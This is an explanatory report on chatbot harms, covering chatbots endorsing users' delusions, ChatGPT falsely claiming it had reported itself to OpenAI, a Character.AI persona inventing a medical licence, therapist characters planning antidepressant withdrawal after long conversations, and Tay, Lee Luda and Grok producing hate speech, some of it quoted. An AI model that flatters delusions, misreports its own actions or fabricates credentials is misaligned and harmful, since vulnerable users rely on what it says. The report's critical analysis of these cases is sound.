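Osler starts from distributed cognition, a family of theories that say thinking can extend beyond the brain into tools and other people. In a well-known thought experiment, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the address of a museum in his notebook. He relies on the notebook as other people rely on memory, so some philosophers consider it part of his memory. Osler imagines an Otto who uses a chatbot instead. If the chatbot adds an invented museum to his list of favourites, he may come to "remember" it, and the mistake becomes part of his remembering.

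Osler's main example of beliefs that start with the user is Jaswant Singh Chail. In December 2021 he told his Replika companion, Sarai, that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Sarai called the plan wise and said it still loved him. Police arrested Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and doctors judged him psychotic. Osler argues that Sarai served as both a notebook and a companion. It helped him develop the plan, and its approval could make a private belief feel shared. A chatbot can do this without having any beliefs, just as Otto's notebook has none.

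The logs support much of this account. On average, chatbots endorsed delusions in 29.4% of their messages, while users did so in 15.5% of theirs. Longer chatbot replies could explain some of that difference, but the chatbots clearly added material of their own. The logs also make it hard to sort cases by who supplied the error. For the participant who believed they could see the future, both of Osler's processes occurred in one conversation. The chatbot first made a mistake about physics, then praised the participant's plan to act on it.

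Her contrast between chatbots and human friends fits Brooks's case less well. She suggests that a human confidant might have questioned Chail's plan, but Brooks asked four people, and their enthusiasm made things worse. Chatbots may differ from friends more in their constant availability than in their tendency to agree.

Osler also doubts that companies can fully solve the problem, because a chatbot has to rely on what users say about their own lives. It cannot tell, for example, whether someone's mother has a fortune hidden in Switzerland. This is a serious difficulty when users describe family quarrels and break-ups. It matters less for claims about tractor beams and faster-than-light travel, which a model can reject without knowing anything about the user. GPT-5.4's 1.2% suggests that developers can greatly reduce agreement with claims of that kind.

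Osler's more ambitious claim, that the delusion itself extends across the person and the chatbot, can't be proved or disproved from the logs, because they record only what both sides wrote. Someone who thinks that beliefs exist only in people's heads could accept every figure in the study. Osler acknowledges that her practical points do not depend on the theory.

### Did the chatbot cause illness?

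Transcripts provide strong evidence that ChatGPT called Brooks sane, falsely claimed to have sent a report to OpenAI, and told other users that it was conscious. The evidence that such replies make people ill is much weaker.

Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses of the participants and no records of their health over time. A person who is becoming manic may sleep less and send thousands of messages, so intense use could be an early symptom, a cause, or both, as in the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues simulated.

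Psychiatrists have also had to rely on second-hand reports. Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and his colleagues reviewed 17 cases described in news articles between April and June 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). Some of the people had gone from ordinary practical use to a consuming fixation. News articles favour dramatic cases and seldom include medical records. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. These notes are better evidence that clinicians are seeing the problem, but they do not show what would have happened to those patients without a chatbot.

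Brooks had no earlier mental illness, his false beliefs grew during the conversation, and they faded after he consulted another chatbot. This supports the view that ChatGPT's replies sustained his beliefs, but it doesn't show that they caused a psychiatric disorder. The Oxford experiment provides controlled evidence that training can make a model agree with more false beliefs, but it measured only the models' answers, not their effect on people. To establish an effect on health, researchers would need to follow similar users of more and less agreeable chatbots over time, with safeguards for anyone who became unwell.

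### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts may have to address the question before that research exists. Brooks is suing OpenAI. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against the company over alleged harms that included delusions and suicide. The following month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

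Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits.

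It may be easier to prove that OpenAI misled the public about safety than that ChatGPT made a particular person ill, because the first claim depends more on what the company knew and told its customers. In its response to the states, OpenAI emphasises children, saying that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. Age-based protections would not have applied to Brooks, an adult.

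## Character.AI: a chatbot that said it was a licensed psychiatrist

OpenAI designed the assistant that misled Allan Brooks, but Character.AI lets users design characters and supplies the model that generates the characters' replies. In 2026, one of these characters told a Pennsylvania state investigator that it was a licensed psychiatrist, and the state sued Character.AI.

### How users make a character

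Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2022. Anyone can make a character with its own personality, history and way of talking. A single line of description can be enough. Other users can find the character by searching. Users had made more than 18 million characters by early 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), which opened the lawsuit on May 1.

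The description leaves out nearly everything about the character, such as her age, where she trained and what she did last year, and the model makes up these details when users ask. This is much of the fun, since people who create a character don't want to write its life story first. But the character can also make claims about itself that neither the company nor the character's maker has chosen or checked.

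### The conversation with Emilie

The investigator opened a free account in Harrisburg, the state capital, and searched for "psychiatry". The search returned many results, and he chose Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked if the chatbot could do the assessment itself, to see whether medication might help. "Well technically, I could," it replied. "It's within my remit as a Doctor."

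Emilie also claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, to have practised for seven years, and to be fully registered with Britain's General Medical Council. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie said it was licensed there too and had done "a stint in Philadelphia". It then gave a licence number, PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number.

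These are allegations, and the complaint quotes selected lines without a full transcript. However, an investigator verified the facts under penalty for false statements. The company has declined to comment on the case itself.

The state also alleges that Emilie had about 45,500 interactions with users by April 17, 2026. One user can have many interactions, so the figure doesn't show how many people used Emilie or how many of them asked about a licence. Emilie was obscure by Character.AI's standards. The most popular therapist character had 7.3 million interactions in January.

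### Why staying in character produced a licence

The model had to continue a conversation between a psychiatrist and a patient. In most writing of that kind, a psychiatrist who is asked about her qualifications answers, usually with a few details. The profile line does not mention Imperial College, so the model probably made up that detail, although Emilie's maker may have written more than the line the state quotes.

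Emilie had just presented itself as a British doctor, so the question about Pennsylvania was harder to answer in character. "No, only in the UK" would have fitted the story. But the user had said he was in Pennsylvania and seemed to want help there, so "yes" was the more agreeable answer, and the stint in Philadelphia made that answer consistent with the British career.

After that, the model could either make an excuse or give a number. A licence number is an arbitrary fact, like the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues discuss, but here no correct number existed. The only accurate reply was that an AI has no licence, and a model trained to stay in character is unlikely to say so.

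The investigator might also have looked like someone playing along, since the profile cast him as a patient and a user who wanted a convincing doctor could have asked the same questions. But breaking character for one message would mildly annoy a player, while a false "yes" could lead someone with depression to rely on an imaginary psychiatrist. Companies therefore have a good reason to train their models to break character whenever a user asks about credentials.

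### Fiction, or a false claim to be licensed?

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone except a medical doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it, or present themselves as authorised to do so. The state argues that Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, broke this law through its AI system when Emilie used the title of psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. On this theory, the state does not have to prove that Emilie's advice was bad. Under the act, it also does not have to show that anyone was injured.

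The Next Web's *A chatbot told a state investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist* raises the objection that a chatbot has no intent and does not understand what a licence is, so treating its output as the practice of medicine requires a substantial legal fiction. The objection is weaker against the charge of false presentation, which depends on what the user was told. It still leaves open who was responsible for the presentation. A user made the character and the model generated the licence number, but the company ran the model and published the result.

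In a statement to NPR, carried in Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026), a company spokesperson defended the characters as "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying". The spokesperson said that every chat has prominent notices to that effect and that the company warns users not to rely on characters for professional advice. According to the law firm Dechert's summary, the company argues that a user who has read that an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

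That argument would be stronger in a private lawsuit, where someone seeks compensation for being misled. Pennsylvania is asking only for an order to stop. Its complaint does not mention the notices, because the state's theory is that claiming to hold a licence is itself the offence. Al Schmidt, who heads the Department of State, said in the Shapiro Administration's announcement of the lawsuit that "you cannot hold yourself out as a licensed medical professional without proper credentials". If he is right, a general notice does not cancel a specific claim to be licensed.

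Character.AI has also argued, in an earlier private case, that the First Amendment barred the claims against it because they challenged expressive speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The argument has some appeal here, since an actor playing a doctor can say on television that she is licensed in Pennsylvania. But a chatbot user can describe his symptoms, ask whether the chatbot is licensed in his state and be told that it is, which a television viewer cannot do.

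A bill that the New York State Senate passed in May 2026 would restrict chatbots in licensed professions, and operators could not escape liability under it by telling users that they are talking to a machine. Dechert notes that Pennsylvania's case does not depend on that bill. The Pennsylvania court had not issued any reported ruling by early December 2026.

### Notices on the platform, claims in the chat

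Character.AI did show users disclaimers. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, reproduces two of them. One appears at the start of a chat with a therapist or psychiatrist character and warns that the character is "not a real person or licensed professional", but it disappears once the user starts messaging. The other stays below the text box in every chat and tells users that the character is an AI and to "treat everything it says as fiction".

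The Next Web reported that medical characters gave consultations "without any disclaimer", which seems to conflict with these notices unless it refers only to the characters' replies. More usefully, it discusses the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. That duty applies to the system as a whole, so a platform could meet it by disclosing that users are talking to software, even if one of its characters falsely claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist.

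Users also have to weigh the notice against what the chatbot tells them. The notice is the same in every chat, whereas Emilie's claim was a direct answer to the investigator's question. A more specific notice contradicts such claims, but it disappears. Some profiles also contradict the notices, and the company sends users emails such as "Therapy bot sent you a message", much as a messaging app would if a friend had written.

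Users would also find it hard to treat everything the characters say as fiction, because much of it is true. Several therapist characters in Hengesbach and Winters' test warned that stopping an antidepressant suddenly can be dangerous. A user who took the notice literally would ignore that warning along with the invented credentials.

### Five therapist characters

For the test, one researcher searched Character.AI for therapists and psychiatrists and chose four of the most used therapist characters and the most popular psychiatrist. The researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their psychiatrist and with Prozac, an antidepressant. Using the platform's default model, the researcher had one continuous conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character.

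| Character | Interactions by January 2026 | Description in its profile | Gave a plan for coming off the medication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 7.3 million | "compassionate Therapist Character" | Yes |
| Psychiatrist | 4.8 million | "trained to diagnose and treat mental health conditions" | Yes |
| Therapy | 3.4 million | "virtual therapist" | No |
| Therapy bot | 1.8 million | "empathetic AI" | No |
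| Therapist (called North) | 1.3 million | "licensed therapist" | No |

One of the five chatbots falsely claimed in conversation to be licensed. Another, called Therapy, invented a medical history, saying "I've been there too" about taking medication that did not suit it. All five promised confidentiality, including Therapy bot, whose profile described it as an AI. One wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," but the company's terms allow it to distribute and commercialise what users write.

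Both characters that gave plans for reducing the dose were cautious at first. When the user first suggested stopping the medication, the Psychiatrist recommended talking to a doctor. It was still giving similar advice more than 30 messages later, but around the 150th message it told the user "I'm proud of you" and began to plan the withdrawal. The most popular Therapist gave its plan after about 97 messages. It replied "Forget the professional advice for a moment" when the user later mentioned that their real psychiatrist thought the drug was helping.

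Hengesbach and Winters describe this as safeguards weakening over time, which is broadly right, although the Therapist's replies did not get steadily worse. At around message 64, the Therapist praised the user's decision to stop. At message 68 it urged supervision by a doctor, and it supplied the plan only later. A user who asked the same question several times could therefore get both good and dangerous advice, and might remember the answer they preferred.

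Five conversations are too few to estimate how often therapist characters behave this way, and the researcher followed a script that pushed toward stopping the medication. The same character might reply differently to another user. But the researcher needed no technical tricks, and a real patient unhappy with Prozac might push in the same direction. The test is good evidence that popular characters could produce these replies in January 2026, and that the notices did not prevent them.

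### Moderating characters that users make

Character.AI's rules forbid users to make characters that give medical advice, but Hengesbach and Winters found such characters through an ordinary search. The company could enforce the rule more strictly by checking profiles and removing those that break it. A simple text search would find North, the "licensed therapist". Emilie's profile is harder to judge because its wording could also introduce a story. A ban on every character with a medical title would remove many that nobody would consult about their health, such as Hannibal Lecter, a fictional psychiatrist.

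Filtering replies would address the problem better. A safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages as allowed or not under a set of rules, could block a reply in which a character claims to hold a real licence. This would occasionally spoil a scene in a hospital drama, which seems a minor drawback. The Next Web reported in May that the company had not indicated whether it would add such a filter. The company pointed to features it had introduced in December 2024, but these addressed other dangers. They included pop-up warnings in conversations about self-harm and time notifications for users under 18.

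User reports work best when the user can see that something is wrong, such as an insult. A user who believes that Emilie is a psychiatrist has no reason to complain. Pennsylvania has set up a form and hotline for reporting chatbots that may be practising a profession without a licence, but these have the same limitation. The state did not depend on a user's complaint in Emilie's case, because its investigator was already looking for such chatbots.

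The company's most drastic change was to bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with characters, starting on November 25, 2025. Several families had already sued over teenagers' suicides and mental health crises, and in January 2026 the company agreed to settle five of those lawsuits on undisclosed terms. The ban could protect many children if the age checks work. But state attorneys general object that the restrictions are voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

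### Hateful and extremist characters

Some users deliberately make offensive characters. For *Character Flaws*, Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, searched Character.AI and four similar platforms for terms related to violent extremism. In January 2025, all five had hateful or extremist characters, but none had more than 50 among its tens or hundreds of thousands of user-made characters.

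Six characters across the platforms impersonated Adolf Hitler and repeated his ideology. About a dozen others portrayed Black or Jewish people as dehumanising stereotypes, apparently so that users could abuse them. At least three impersonated George Floyd, a Black man killed by police in 2020. Most characters based on mass shooters seemed instead to be made for erotic role-play, with the murders as a backstory.

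The true numbers are probably higher, because a keyword search misses characters whose makers used other words or spellings. A count of characters also gives little idea of how many people talked to them. But even several times as many would be a tiny fraction of the characters users have made, so most people are unlikely to come across one by accident.

Unlike the Replika companions that insulted users unprompted, these characters have prejudice written into their descriptions by their makers. A moderator can find it there, and the company can delete the character without changing the model. If a character with an innocent description turns abusive, deleting characters does not help, and the company would have to retrain the model or filter its replies.

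### Kentucky's allegations

Kentucky's lawsuit may include a case of that kind. In March 2025 a user emailed Character.AI's help centre to report that a chatbot had become aggressive. According to the email, the chatbot mocked the user for having a mental illness and told them to throw themselves off a bridge.

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI in January 2026 but blacked out many details. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026), a Reuters article, describes the unredacted version he filed on October 7. The state alleges that in 2025 one chatbot called a user who felt bad about their appearance "ugly as hell" and recommended starvation. Another allegedly encouraged someone who was thinking about cutting themselves. Kentucky calls the company's products defective and says that at least some of the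 users were children.

Horwitz points out that the circumstances of these chats are unclear. Graphika had found characters on Character.AI whose makers designed them to bully people into eating less. If the user had opened one of those, the model was following the character's description, and the company's main failure was leaving the character online. If the user had opened an ordinary character, the fault lay with the model or the filters on its replies. The user could have been harmed in either case, but the two failures need different remedies.

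Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, though it has said that it prioritises users' safety. Kentucky has to show that the product was unsafe, while Pennsylvania has to show that a character's claim to be licensed counts as the company's own. Neither case had a reported judgment by early December.

### The bankruptcy

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its business. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It did not say how much each contributed, so the announcement is not proof that lawsuits over chatbots' statements caused the bankruptcy. The cost of running a largely free service for millions of people may also have contributed.

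Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the bankruptcy court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists Pennsylvania and Kentucky among the signatories. The states reserved the right to object to a particular sale later, and said that any sale would have to address the company's outstanding safety and privacy problems. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the 42 attorneys general who moved to block the sale in November say the company holds chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors.

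The company announced the winning bids on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a new company backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, would take over the app, the brand and the AI models. Its bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay $20 million for other assets, including a permanent licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

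Character Technologies denies selling user data to a data buyer. It says accounts, characters and chat histories will move to the new owner so that people can keep using them, but that the transfer will exclude the accounts of users under 18. Adults' conversations that a therapist character promised to keep "just between you and me" would therefore pass to a company that did not exist when they took place. The buyer has said it will maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete them around December 31 if the judge approves.

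## Tay, Lee Luda and Grok: how chatbots came to repeat hate speech

Three companies designed Tay, Lee Luda and Grok to be friendly or amusing, but all three chatbots produced hate speech. The Hitler characters on Character.AI, by contrast, were hateful because users had designed them that way. Tay's hate speech came mainly from users who set out to corrupt it, and Luda's came from private messages its maker had collected. Grok's maker, xAI, blames three lines of instructions for Grok's.

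### Tay and the users who baited it

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. The company already ran XiaoIce, a chatbot with about 40 million users in China. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes Tay as a test of whether a similar chatbot would work in a very different culture. Within a day, users had baited Tay into racist and antisemitic posts, including praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline.

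Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, which it did not describe. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began by parroting other users and went on to generate inflammatory posts of its own. Parroting involves no learning, since the chatbot only publishes a user's words under its own name. The posts Tay generated itself are more worrying because they suggest that the abuse had affected how it composed its replies.

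Tay's website advertised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. But Microsoft's apology does not explain how Tay used its conversations, so the popular story that Twitter taught Tay to be racist is plausible but only partly documented.

Microsoft had filtered Tay's language, studied how different groups of people used it, and stress-tested it. But the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience", and people who want to enjoy a chatbot are unlikely to look for weaknesses that would embarrass its maker. OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o had a similar limitation nine years later.

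Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users. On March 30 it accidentally put Tay back online during a test, and Tay posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft then shut it down again.

### Lee Luda and the private messages

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Luda attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that by early January, users were complaining of replies that were vulgar, racist, homophobic or contemptuous of disabled people.

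Luda's replies came from other people's chats. Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that analysed the emotions in conversations users submitted from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service. The company trained Luda on about 9.4 billion of these messages, from 600,000 people. When a user wrote to Luda, the program replied with a message selected from a database of 100 million written by women in their twenties.

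Luda could therefore insult someone even if no user had taught it to. It could repeat to a stranger a prejudiced remark that a woman had once typed to a friend. Harmless messages could also become hateful in a new context. Someone might have written "Ugh, I can't stand them" about her exams, but the same words would be hateful in reply to a question about gay people. Deleting every message with an offensive word would not have removed this one, because it contains none.

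The design also exposed private information. *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Kim, 2021) reports that Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers in its answers. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses before training. The company had also posted 1,431 of the messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, revealing first names, places and relationships.

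In April 2021 the commission penalised Scatter Lab for eight violations of privacy law. It rejected the company's argument that users had agreed to all this by accepting terms that mentioned "New Service Development", because users could not have guessed from those words that their messages would be used in a chatbot. The penalty was 103.3 million won (about $92,900), or about 15 US cents for each person whose messages the company used. It consisted of a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million, according to the AI Incident Database. A class action over the same data led to a judgment in Seoul in June 2025, which is under appeal, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

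Like Italy's fine against Replika's maker, the penalty concerned personal data, not hateful replies. Scatter Lab had taken Luda offline in January 2021, and it relaunched the chatbot in 2022 with new filters against abusive language. Such filters could catch many insults but would not fix the privacy problem, because personal details such as home addresses contain no abusive language.

### Grok's instructions before July 2025

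Grok is a general assistant made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X in 2025. X users can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million such requests in the last week of August 2025. Most people wanted information or a fact-check, but 12.4% of the interactions the researchers classified were creative and 12.8% asked for opinions or advice. Half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after two days, so an offensive reply usually reaches few people unless someone shares it.

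A system prompt applies to all these conversations, so one change can alter millions of replies. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it.

In May, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. When one user asked whether a report about a pitcher's pay was accurate, the reply did not mention baseball. There is no evidence of organised killings of white farmers in South Africa (Czopek, 2025, *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

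In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 am on May 14, bypassing the company's review. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The instruction was present in every thread, which would explain why the subject kept appearing in unrelated ones. xAI did not say who had made the change or publish its wording.

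Grok replied to one user that a "rogue employee" was responsible. This reply is not independent evidence, because a chatbot has no inside information about its maker's staff unless someone includes it in the prompt or the chatbot retrieves a report online.

In the same month, Grok expressed doubt that about six million Jews had been murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the same prompt change was the cause.

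xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor replies around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

The dates below come from Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, Czopek's article, and xAI's account as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Times are Pacific.

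| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 4 | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| July 6 | xAI tells Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated |
| July 7, about 11 pm | A software update adds a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt |
| July 8, morning | xAI notices the offensive replies and starts to investigate |
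| July 8, afternoon | xAI suspends Grok's text replies, about 16 hours after the update |
| July 9 | xAI releases a new model, Grok 4 |
| July 11 | xAI apologises and publishes its explanation |

In one of the most widely seen threads, Grok misidentified a woman in a screenshot. It linked her to an X account with the surname Steinberg and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in floods in Texas, then added "every damn time", an antisemitic catchphrase about Jewish surnames. The account seemed to have nothing to do with the woman, and the screenshot appeared to come from a video made in 2021 or earlier.

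When a user asked which historical figure could best "deal with this problem", Grok named Hitler. It later described rounding people up and sending them to camps as effective. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

### The three lines that xAI blamed

According to xAI, the update on July 7 activated "deprecated" code, which the company no longer intended to use. That code added about a dozen instructions to Grok's prompt. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran ablations, in which engineers remove one part of a system and repeat a test to see what changes. Here that would mean deleting an instruction and checking whether Grok still gave a hateful reply to a thread that had produced one before.

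xAI said this process identified three lines. They told Grok to:

- "tell it like it is", without worrying about offending the politically correct;
- pick up a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the reply;
- reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging, and not repeat information already in the post.

xAI did not report how often Grok produced hate speech with and without each line, so outsiders cannot tell which line mattered most. Removing lines one at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose that Grok, with all its instructions in place, wrote hateful replies to 40 of 100 saved threads. If deleting the tone line cut that to 5, the line would matter. But if either of two lines were enough to produce all 40, deleting only one would change nothing. The company said it ran several ablations and other experiments, which may have covered such combinations.

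The effect of the instruction to reflect the tone of earlier posts is the easiest to explain. When someone tags Grok, the model receives those posts along with its instructions, and being told to reflect their tone makes similar language more probable. That might mean slang and teasing among football fans, but in a thread full of neo-Nazis, much of the tone is contempt for Jews, which a reply can hardly match without repeating the prejudice.

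The instruction not to repeat information may have made Grok's hate speech worse. If a post already contains an antisemitic insult, a reply that fits the thread but adds something new is likely to be more extreme. Other users then reply to Grok's post, and the next request starts from a more extreme thread. xAI did not describe the process in these terms, but it said the instructions made Grok reinforce users' leanings, "including any hate speech in the same X thread".

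Musk said on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This explanation fits the question about historical figures, which assumed that Jewish people were a problem to be dealt with. It fits less well with Engadget's report that Grok made Nazi references without prompting in some cases, which a model that only copied its threads would not have done.

### Explanations from outside xAI

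Michigan Public reported that Grok's behaviour appeared to stem from the "politically incorrect" instruction of July 6, which xAI removed on July 8. That instruction was in the published prompt and required claims to be well substantiated. It is easy to confuse with the first of the three lines that xAI later blamed, which came from the old code, encouraged Grok to offend people and did not require evidence.

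The timing mostly supports xAI's explanation. The praise for Hitler came after the software update and about two days after the company added the published line. However, *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) describes posts criticising Hollywood's Jewish executives soon after Musk's July 4 announcement. If some of those came before the update, the old code cannot explain all the posts.

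xAI evidently did not think the "politically incorrect" instruction was the main cause, because it put a stricter version into the revised prompt. According to The Decoder, the new wording requires "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". Grok did not immediately return to praising Hitler, which suggests that such a line is not enough to cause that behaviour by itself. But xAI had also replaced the model by then, so this is not a clean test.

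Other experts pointed to the training data. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, since developers first train language models on unfiltered text from the internet. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that Grok was trained partly on X posts, which can be full of conspiracy theories. He added that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

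These explanations are compatible with xAI's. An instruction can elicit antisemitic text only if the model is able to produce it and later training has not stopped it from doing so as an assistant. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That may be true of the software error, but another model given the same instructions might not have praised Hitler. xAI could test this by running several models on the same threads and counting the hateful replies, but its statement included no such comparison.

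Musk had also asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training Grok. The replies included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that second-hand smoke exposure isn't real. If xAI trained a model on such replies without checking them, the falsehoods would become part of the model, and editing the system prompt would not remove them.

Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, said that chatbots reflect their creators. There is something to this, since Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and the July 6 instructions addressed that complaint. But Grok does not simply repeat its owner's opinions. In November 2026 it criticised Musk for his contact with a Nazi on X, according to Landymore (2026), in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*. (Whether chatbots have a consistent political slant requires controlled comparisons,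 not a collection of striking replies.)

### Deletion and suspension

xAI deleted many of the posts, but users had already saved screenshots. The MechaHitler name also returned through web search. When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet because it didn't have one, found a meme about the earlier posts, and answered "MechaHitler". xAI then told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, a change documented by Willison (2025). Deleting a chatbot's posts does not stop it from finding other people's copies of them.

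Suspending Grok worked better because it stopped all new text replies, including ones that a filter would have missed. But xAI noticed the problem in the morning and did not suspend Grok until the afternoon. In May, xAI had promised a monitoring team that was supposed to speed up its responses. An automatic limit could also help, for example by pausing public replies whenever the number flagged as hateful rises sharply.

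### Published system prompts

*xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* found that when xAI began publishing its prompts, it and Anthropic were two of the only major AI companies to do so. The policy was of some use in July, because journalists could read the instructions added on July 6 and ask whether they had caused the hateful replies.

The history of Grok's prompts that xAI published did not include the instructions the company eventually blamed. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison points out that the line about offending people who are politically correct appears nowhere in that history, which xAI was updating by hand. He recommends publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use.

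That would be a clear improvement, but it would have to cover everything the model receives. The harmful lines in July came from a separate piece of code, so publishing only the main prompt file would have missed them. A more reliable method would record the full text sent to the model and publish every instruction in it, leaving out what users wrote.

Publishing a prompt also helps only if someone recognises a dangerous line in it. Few readers would expect "Understand the tone" to produce praise for Hitler, because it looks like ordinary advice about good manners. Testing the prompt on hostile threads before release is more likely to reveal the danger. xAI said that it already tested Grok before releases and that, after the incident, it simulated the threads that had gone wrong. Those simulations can show that the old fault is gone, but any new instructions must be tested separately.

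Even a complete prompt does not show how a chatbot was trained. After the apology, The Decoder noted that there was still little public information about Grok's training data or how xAI had shaped its behaviour.

### Checks before posting

On July 9, xAI said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", in a statement quoted by CBS News. It did not say whether the check was a safety classifier, a list of forbidden words or something else. Checking finished replies has an advantage over editing instructions because it can work whether the hateful words came from a user, the training data or the prompt.

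In Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, computer scientist Talia Ringer says that a real fix would probably require retraining the model and calls filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids". Retraining is more thorough but takes time. A company can use a filter in the meantime, and may still need one afterwards.

Toxic language appears rare in the largest public sample of Grok's replies. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025. A toxicity detector flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. Three people then read those replies to see what had led to them.

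Most of the flagged replies followed one of two patterns. In the first, users asked Grok to play a character, such as the rapper Snoop Dogg adding swear words to a translation. In the second, Grok matched a hostile user's language, even when the information it gave was correct. One flagged reply, from March 2025, called the user a "dipshit" while accurately describing a deleted government web page. Grok's tone was therefore already abusive before the code update in July.

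The detector found no threats and no attacks on people's identity, although the sample covered July. This suggests that the figure misses some of the worst cases. Moderators may have deleted them before the researchers collected the posts, so Migliarini and colleagues call their rate a conservative lower bound. An automatic detector can also miss hatred expressed without offensive words, as in "every damn time", a phrase that is harmless in most conversations.

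The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested how well six models recognise and counter antisemitic and extremist content. It held more than 25,000 chats between August and October 2025, according to JNS, so all came after xAI's repairs. Tom's Guide reported that Grok finished last with 21 points out of 100 and Anthropic's Claude came first with 80.

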